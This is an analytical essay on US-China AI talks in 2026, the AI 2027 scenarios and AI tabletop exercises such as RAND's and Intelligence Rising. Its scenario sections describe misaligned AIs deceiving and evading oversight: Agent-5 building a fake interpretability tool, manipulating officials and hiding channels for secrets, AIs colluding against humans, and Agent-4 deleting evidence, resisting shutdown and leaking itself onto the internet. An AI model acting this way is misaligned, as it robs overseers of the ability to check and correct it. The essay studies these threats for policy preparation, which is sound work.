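Four days after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). A president who sees cooperation mainly as a cost to business probably thinks racing adds little danger, and in the illustration that belief leaves almost no room for a deal.

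### The November dialogue and the Shenzhen summit

The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. A Chinese negotiator told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the two sides would take up specific issues at the next exchange. The account's post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") suggested an agenda. The governments would first decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The post also called for more countries to have a say.

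A shared ceiling would depend on definitions like these, because the two governments can't agree on when to stop training a dangerous model unless they agree on which models are dangerous.

In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, a week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

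The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, at their third summit of the year. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and repeated his call for human control, according to the official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026).

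The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both armed forces kept to this, a machine would be less likely to start a war. But it would not slow an intelligence explosion, which takes place inside companies. Bessent also described no way to check compliance, and each country would find it very hard to tell from outside whether a person or a program had made the other's military decisions.

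It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials may have counted that as the next meeting of the dialogue. But neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor the official Chinese account mentions a separate session. In a Caixin article on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote only that the next meeting was due that month.

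Abiri welcomed the incident channel but noted that it works only after something has gone wrong. He thought the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would still come late in an intelligence explosion, because OpenBrain's most dangerous models speed up research long before anyone considers releasing them.

The real talks were far from Plan A on chips. In the plan, the two governments first establish joint control of chips, but in 2026 Washington kept its chip controls out of the negotiations. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, it tightened them and restricted China's use of advanced chips in foreign datacentres. Bessent said America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to keep its technological lead. The Chinese had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because they were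 trying to build their own supply chain. As that supply chain grows, Washington will find it harder to offer access to chips in exchange for inspections.

The 2026 talks did bring AI to both leaders' attention earlier than in *AI 2027*, where Chinese overtures begin only in August 2027. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues in its title for regular contact. If a crisis made both leaders want a deal, officials who already knew one another could build on their earlier discussions. Britain, France and the UN Secretary-General were also promoting wider agreements that November, but only Washington and Beijing could open most of the world's AI datacentres to inspection.

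Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng's newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip export controls.

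## When leaders rely on the AI for advice

In both endings of *AI 2027*, AIs design the treaty that the US and China eventually sign. By then, officials in both countries depend on AI advisers to explain the technology, the rival's plans and their own options. The AI therefore influences how governments react to it, and the result depends on the AI's goals and whether anyone can verify them.

### How Agent-5 wins over Washington

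In the race ending, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-4 has secretly designed it to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 learns office politics from the company's emails and messages, and begins by manipulating the Oversight Committee, which helps run the company. It hides evidence that would make the committee stop and produces evidence that would make it grant more autonomy. For example, it builds a fake interpretability tool, which supposedly reads a model's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

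Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose the committee sees a 40% chance that Agent-5 is misaligned. Its members believe that an aligned model would pass the tool's check 95% of the time and a misaligned one only 20% of the time. After one pass, they should lower their estimate to:

(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 12%

A second, independent pass lowers the chance that the model is misaligned to 3%. But if Agent-5 controls the tool, a misaligned model passes as often as an aligned one, so the passes provide no information and the chance is still 40%. The members have reasoned correctly from a false belief about the test. Good behaviour can mislead people in the same way. In 2029 the public's trust grows with every week that passes without treachery, although a misaligned AI waiting for a better moment would also behave well.

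In December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video as a charming avatar, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. A few officials refuse to use it, but rivals who do outperform them. The government runs separate copies on secure computers for classified work, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for those copies to pass on secrets.

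Agent-5 then starts to influence policy. It plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests and brokers favours, perhaps by telling one official that a certain senator might support their agenda in return for help. It mostly obeys the rules and does something like blackmail only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. A few people notice the slant in its advice, but their evidence is circumstantial. Earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons and mass disinformation haven't come true, so most people ignore the new ones.

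### The arms race and the deal of 2029

In early 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Both AIs are misaligned, and they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then convinces the US military that China is using AI to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons within a few months that can resist all of these. American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Once both countries start building, each military can see the other's real weapons, so its own AI's warnings look correct.

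By 2029 the buildup frightens the whole world, and the AIs propose a way to end it. Both countries would replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America and China to flourish. Under international monitoring, each country replaces the chips that ran its old AI. But Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

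The design gives governments that don't trust each other a way to deter cheating. A country that breaks the agreement after replacing 30% of its chips must fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. The forecasters think such treaties could work once people know how to align a superintelligence, because the same methods could train an AI to uphold a treaty. In the race ending, the governments use the design without having solved alignment. Their inspectors can confirm that the chips are new but can't determine Consensus-1's goals.

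### An honest adviser in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the President gets advice from Safer-3, which OpenBrain has aligned. By February 2028 it runs as 400,000 copies at 75 times human speed and prepares reports on the hundred questions it predicts a user will ask next. It warns that racing to crush China could lead to nuclear war. The President also consults the Oversight Committee and human advisers, and still chooses to race, so honest advice doesn't ensure a cautious decision.

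People can check this adviser better than they could check Agent-5. The adviser's reasoning is too complex for humans to follow, but an older, trusted model can read it. Committee members can read one another's logs, so none of them can secretly get the adviser's help with the 2028 election. After an argument, the committee gives both major parties equal access, partly because somebody might otherwise blow the whistle.

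In May 2028 OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its next model, Safer-4, and secretly instructs it to improve public opinion of AI. An aligned AI can still manipulate people if its owners ask it to. The researchers' checks are also getting weaker, because AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe.

At a summit in June, some American delegates wear earpieces to hear Safer-4, while the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops. Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is misaligned and designs tests that China can run in its datacentres. DeepCent-2 passes them, perhaps because it runs the datacentres' security. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty. Consensus-1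 enforces both the public treaty and the secret deal. In 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the Party's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and the government falls.

### What changes when AIs compete

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026) describes a different scenario from *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Alignment is also slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and persuasion plays a larger role.

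The government gets an earlier warning when a competitor's AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Congress then requires companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks in October 2027, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the best model from a rival company, to examine each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has deleted the worst evidence from its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. But experts judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President shuts it down.

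Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and in November it leaks itself onto the internet. It contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and claims Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It admits they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the US even less. Leaders who already fear being left behind find this persuasive, and more than a dozen countries start using Agent-4. It also helps criminal gangs so that governments will need its help to fight crime.

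The US threatens to punish countries that use Agent-4 and offers others access to Elara-3 and 15% of America's AI compute. In December Iran attacks an American company's datacentre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the US continues. American leaders want to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them to negotiate, because misaligned AIs are behind the threats and don't fear retaliation as humans do.

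| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's adviser | Agent-5, misaligned | Safer-4, aligned | Elara-3, aligned |
| China's adviser | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned | Deep-2, misaligned |
| What the White House knows about the AIs' bargain | Only the public treaty | All of it | All of it |
| What happens to humanity | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | Survives, with most of space under American influence | Survives, but gives up three-quarters of space |

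Elara-3 gives the President evidence about Agent-4 that doesn't come from Agent-4 or its maker, and it later gives advice that serves American interests. In the scenario, each decision affects the next, so the US makes better choices once it consults Elara-3, while governments that consult Agent-4 or Deep-2 make increasingly poor ones.

But the better outcome isn't good evidence for competition or government competence, because the scenario also makes alignment easier. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the President would have heard from two dishonest AIs. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the story, finds its crisis and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. One reader thought the leaders were far too attentive, and predicted that evidence against Agent-4 would make headlines for a day before politics returned to normal. On that view, an honest AI would need to be very persuasive to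 get people to act on the truth.

### Trusted forecasters in Plan A

Plan A also relies on AI advice, but tries to make it trustworthy first. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, today's forecasting tools develop into many kinds of advisers that voters, politicians and journalists use to predict the effects of policies. People would then support reforms that now seem too ambitious, because forecasters they trust could show them what would happen without them.

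The tools already exist in a simple form. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Two AIs put the chance of the event at 7% and 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster put it at 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and the outcome might not be known until 2040.

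Forecasters earn trust through a record of correct predictions, which is easiest to build on questions whose outcomes are known soon. No such record exists for the most important questions in Plan A, such as whether a policy would prevent an AI takeover. A misaligned AI could also forecast honestly for years and lie only when its future was at stake. Plan A therefore has AIs from other companies and countries watch each AI and report anything suspicious to humans. That makes deception harder unless the AIs collude, as they do in *AI 2027*.

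Around 2040, if governments are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final control of nuclear weapons. Humans still make everyday policy, but an AI can refuse to launch missiles for a leader who is attempting a coup. Governments place this much trust in AIs after years of alignment research, whereas senior officials in *AI 2027* start to depend on Agent-5 within weeks.

### What experiments on voters measured

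Several experiments have tested how well current AI can change people's minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, some of the chatbots began to argue against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other voters used a normal chatbot for all eight weeks, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their view. In an earlier test, participants discussed social media, and some of them had a chatbot that secretly favoured it.

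| What the chatbot did | Change in opinion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Slipped arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Gave a secretly favourable view of a topic that people had to discuss | 0.168, falling to 0.101 after three weeks |
| Argued openly in a single conversation | 0.36 |

In a vote on a basic income, the eight weeks of hidden arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The hidden arguments did little partly because 40% of the people assigned to them never encountered the subject. But even those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because the chatbot mentioned basic income only briefly.

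Velez and colleagues conclude that companies would struggle to persuade voters secretly. This is less reassuring in the case of officials, who would ask an AI about the policy it was trying to influence. The social media test is closer to their situation, because participants were already discussing the subject when the chatbot slanted its answers. Officials would also have much longer conversations. Velez and colleagues quote *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports that long conversations full of information change political attitudes most. In the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI also produced sizable changes in what people did.

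The effects on officials might also be smaller. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, whereas a defence secretary probably has firm opinions about China. And participants noticed the bias even in the restrained version, rating their chatbot slightly more biased than other people rated the normal one. Outsiders could detect such a bias in a public chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions, but they couldn't do this with a secret adviser on a classified network. The experiments used models available in 2026, so they can't set an upper limit on what Agent-5 could do.

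### Resistance to persuasion and the value of good advice

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that an AI could write irresistible text, because humans have spent 300,000 years learning to be sceptical of shamans and leaders. The commenter suggests that a superintelligence with access to surveillance systems could instead blackmail the 10,000 most powerful people in the country.

The forecasters reply that Agent-5 succeeds mainly because its advice is better and faster than anyone else's, which requires neither irresistible text nor mass blackmail. They aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything, and they say their plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Many important people already believe it is safe, and they have voters, jobs and China to worry about. Scepticism protects people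 less well from Agent-5 than from a bad adviser, because Agent-5 gives excellent advice on almost everything. An official who tested it on a hundred ordinary problems would find it reliable and might then trust it on the one question where its interests differ from the country's.

Governments don't usually rely on one person's judgement, however. Staff check a proposal, other departments object and the opposition looks for mistakes. This works only if those people have independent sources of information. By early 2028 Agent-5 advises most senior officials, so a president who asks four of them for a second opinion may hear the same AI's view four times. An AI adviser from a rival developer would help more, as Elara-3 does, provided the two AIs weren't colluding.

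Real governments had begun to depend on AI by 2026, at least as a tool. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon valued Claude enough to threaten to force the company to supply it, and then gave itself six months to stop using it. But this doesn't show that senior officials were following Claude's advice.

Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen to keep a human involved in major military operations wouldn't prevent leaders from depending on the AI for advice. A general who approves an attack because an AI has misdescribed the enemy's plans is still involved in the decision. To protect the general's judgement, the military would also need a source of intelligence that the AI didn't control.

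## What people do when they play the leaders

In a written scenario, the same few people decide what the President, the General Secretary and the AI do, whereas in a tabletop exercise players make those decisions and may surprise the organisers. Three groups have described such exercises in some detail: RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation; a group of academics who run a game called Intelligence Rising; and the AI Futures Project, which drew on its own games to write *AI 2027*.

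| Exercise | Runs | Players per session | Whom they play | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 | The US President's senior security advisers | 2 hours |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11 to 14 | The US President's senior security advisers | 2 hours |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 | The US, China and two technology companies | 4 to 5 hours |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before April 2025 | About 12 | Governments, companies, safety researchers and the AI | Rounds of 30 minutes |

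Nobody in these two RAND exercises plays the President or China. The exercises can show what advice a president might hear, but not how a race would develop, because the organisers script China's actions in advance.

### A Chinese moonshot and an American claim

RAND sets its "Day After AGI" exercises 12 to 18 months in the future and otherwise leaves the world as it is. The players act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them on a crisis, they discuss options from their staff and recommend a course of action to the President. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

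*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

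The players had to judge two technical claims that they couldn't check, China's timetable and the company's announcement. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, about a fifth of the fictional Chinese programme's one-year timetable. Many players also wanted to remove obstacles facing American companies. They often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

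The players' advice then depended on their beliefs about AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI endangering humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' views on what a country gains by getting AGI before its rival also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

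How long players thought they had to respond also depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. So the belief that AGI is decisive makes leaders more willing to take risks and to skip the reviews that might catch a mistake.

All six groups faced the same crisis, so these disagreements are good evidence that a briefing alone doesn't determine what advisers recommend. They are weaker evidence about which advice would prevail, because the exercise opens with news of a Chinese crash programme, and there was no public sign of a real one by December 2026. Players who heard from the American company first might have seen a problem of domestic regulation before they saw a race. RAND could test this by running the two turns in reverse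 order.

### An attack with several suspects

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

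In another *Infinite Potential* report on the four runs, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the US should do | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
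| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly before the AI spreads | Essential partner |

The players saw these responses as incompatible. The US could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to help shut down networks. The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive action. A rogue AI would therefore benefit if its attack looked Chinese, because the two governments best able to contain it would be preparing to fight each other.

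Whoever was responsible, the players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate datacentres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut down only those. With nothing better available, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Many also pointed out that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government couldn't analyse the agents without their help.

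Finding a gap like the missing list of systems to unplug is perhaps the most useful result a game can produce. The gap exists whether or not such an attack ever happens, and officials could fill it now. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to settle everything beforehand. They use the exercises to find out what people will wish they had prepared.

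The four groups differed widely in experience. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts. One group was all officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

According to Rich Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios by October 2025, with the goal of helping people prepare rather than predicting what will happen. RAND has since expanded the series. A further *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, on an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French policymakers played cabinet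 members. Serving officials are closer to the people who would really decide, but these officials' countries have little control over an American or Chinese AI project.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which China has its own team. Three of the designers ran 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the three learned.

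Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and divides up its research effort. It can keep some of these choices secret. Nobody knows what the other teams have chosen until the facilitator works out all the results at once, often by rolling dice. Teams accumulate money and military, diplomatic and cyber power as they move towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a final roll decides whether it is safe.

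If research is public, the companies almost always start to race. In most games the governments race too, by funding their countries' companies or buying their services, and in a large minority of games the governments compete directly. The companies spend much of their time telling both governments how important safety is, but in their own research they tend to neglect it until the last moment or try to get governments to pay for it.

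In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance doesn't explain this. The rules may partly explain it. Teams have victory conditions, and several teams often reach transformative AI in the last turn, when a team that waits may not get another chance to win. A real president would have more reason to wait, because they would have to live with the consequences.

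In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks to stop the other side from deploying its AI. In about a third of the most recent games, China invades Taiwan and seizes TSMC's factories because it needs chips. This sets Western companies back but doesn't stop them. Over the years they ran the game, the facilitators became much more worried about war. They also became more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, because they thought that would be far better than a catastrophe.

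Few games produce an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When one does, the facilitator may ask each party privately whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the players have put more work into verification, but usually at least one team with a large research programme cheats anyway. Talks that begin near the end of a game, under time pressure, mostly fail.

Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. In the best games, players recognised the size of the problem early, spent years building trust and agreed on strict verification. Deciding to pause before reaching AGI often helped too, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic. Players were sometimes willing to stop while the most powerful systems were still some way off, but never when they had one ready to deploy. If leaders behave the same way, a limit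 is more likely to work if they agree to it early than if it depends on them holding back once a system is ready.

Some of the game's other lessons come from its rules. Government policy in the game is usually slow and reactive, but the designers deliberately made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Chinese teams nationalise companies more easily than American teams, but facilitators make American teams pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts. These assumptions may be sensible, but the players' behaviour doesn't confirm them.

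American teams very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, apparently because the AI companies had become too rich and influential by the time anyone wanted to. The Pentagon's later threat to use the Act against Anthropic and the June order on the company's models suggest that an American administration would use legal force against an AI company more readily than the teams did, at least before the company had grown as powerful as those in the late game.

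Statements such as "almost always" and "in most games" are the facilitators' impressions. They filled in a form about what happened for only 17 of the 43 games. They also had to improvise. One recalled being caught off guard in an online game when the team playing Alphabet openly broke an American-led agreement by starting AGI research. The facilitator later thought that Alphabet would have done this secretly, and that dice should have decided whether it succeeded. A different ruling could have changed the rest of that game.

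### Playing the AI

In the AI Futures Project's game, a player also takes the role of the AI. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who has played that role, describes a game with about a dozen people around a conference table. Two played the US President and his chief of staff, and one man represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, with AI improving at the pace in *AI 2027*. A facilitator from the team that wrote that scenario guided the game.

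The organisers used dice to set the AI's initial values, because they think nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably want what its developers intend. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. In a later game, the AI's possible goals included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. This uncertainty makes the exercise more informative, because if the AI were always hostile, experienced players would refuse to trust it, and the organisers would learn nothing about how leaders might treat an AI whose loyalty they couldn't determine.

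A person can't play a superintelligence accurately, so a game could understate or overstate its abilities. Adler points out that a real one would probably make better plans. Participants may also give the AI abilities that a real one would never have. In the later game, AIs took effective control of the world by persuasion before they were superhuman at it, because everyone important needed an AI adviser by then. The participant who reported this wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. A player in another AI exercise also found that the result depended heavily on when the AI became superhumanly persuasive, and the organisers have to assume when that happens.

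### When only one government is worried

One participant in the AI Futures exercises has compared two games, each with a different government afraid of AI. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American leadership was far more worried and competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

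The AIs easily won the other game, "Optimal China", in which the Chinese leadership was worried and competent and regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The companies, safety researchers and other governments behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life.

The participant attributed this to China having much less leverage. When the US leads and proposes a pause, it gives up a race it would probably win, so China is happy with almost any deal that offers it a share of the future. In the first game, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the US. When China proposes the pause, it asks the US to give up its lead and has little to offer in return. Even if China were ahead in safety and put all its resources into catching up on chips, an American government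 that didn't fear an AI takeover could still refuse.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and wanted to run the game again with China pushing harder for a deal early on. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which is too little time to build up a chip industry or win over allies. A worried China that started several years earlier might do better.

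China might have found some leverage in Taiwan's chip factories, which became more valuable in the game after conventional missile strikes destroyed datacentres and much of the world's compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Taiwan makes enough chips each month to add 4% to the world's stock. If strikes destroy three-quarters of the stock, the same monthly output adds 16%. Whoever controlled the factories could then gain on everyone else four times as fast. If China could threaten the factories, the US would have good reason to bargain, but also more reason to fight for them.

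The two games contrast sharply, but each was run only once. The AI's goals were drawn anew for each game, and in "Optimal China" they were strongly power-seeking, with some ethical limits. Friendlier goals might have saved the humans even without a pause. The organisation that ran the games also produced *AI 2027*, in which the General Secretary's offer of concessions fails for much the same reason, so the two results are not independent. A better test would keep the AI's goals and the starting date fixed, change only which government was worried, and repeat each version several times.

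The game also exposed a weakness in American companies' safety tests. They failed to catch the AI's desire for power because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. During a power struggle inside one American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. A government planning to oversee an AI company could check both before a crisis.

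Players can lose even after agreeing to a worldwide shutdown. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player describes another AI tabletop game, with well-known AI thinkers and former officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players agreed to unplug the servers in every country. But this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players lost in the sense that they largely agreed afterwards that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, but they never played out how. The game is therefore good evidence that a shutdown needs preparation, but it provides only the players' opinion on whether a hidden AI with so little compute could recover.

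### Why games don't give probabilities

Suppose every group in an exercise does the same thing, and the groups are a random sample of how real governments would behave. The lowest true frequency *p* of that behavior that fits the results at the 95% confidence level is given by *p*ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of runs.

| Runs, all with the same result | Lowest frequency that fits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
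| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 43 | 93% |

One run of "Optimal China" would thus be compatible with the AIs winning only one such game in 20. Four unanimous runs of Robot Insurgency couldn't establish that even half of real committees would respond the same way. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are a larger sample, but the calculation assumes a random one, and the players were mostly young, educated and affluent, and largely from Europe and North America. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Another hundred games with similar people would reduce the role of luck but wouldn't make the sample more representative of presidents.

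The portrayals of Chinese leaders are the hardest to trust. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the US and none in China, while eight were fully online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many players were much more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones, though they doubt that confidence makes a portrayal accurate. In their games, China is usually more predictable than the US and at least as careful about safety. This might reflect how Beijing would act, or only how Western players imagine a government without elections. Chinese players could help settle the question, although people who know the Communist Party well may not feel free to portray its leader frankly.

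Americans also have trouble playing their own leaders. They weren't good at switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one when an election in the game required it. Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that who holds power in the US is one of the biggest variables, and that he would like members of the Trump administration to play. We would learn more about this administration from their choices than from another session with researchers.

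Players also have nothing real to lose, which may make them reckless or let them propose generous deals that no politician could defend at home. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan wargame in which a human team and an AI each acted as the US National Security Council. The humans consistently raised the stakes and signalled that they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the conflict. The humans also shifted their attention from immediate provocations to longer-term strategy, while the AI's priorities hardly changed. But the war was simulated for both, so the comparison can't show whether real officials would be as bold as the human players.

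An organiser could use language models as players and run thousands of games cheaply. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns against basing policy or crisis plans on such games without a safety case that others can audit. If a model plays the leaders and also decides what happens next, its choice of words affects both what a government attempts and whether the attempt succeeds. The same bias could then recur in every run. Matlin would use the games to test the models. An AI adviser that pushes a simulated crisis towards war has shown a fault, but good behaviour in the game doesn't prove that an adviser is safe for a real president to consult.
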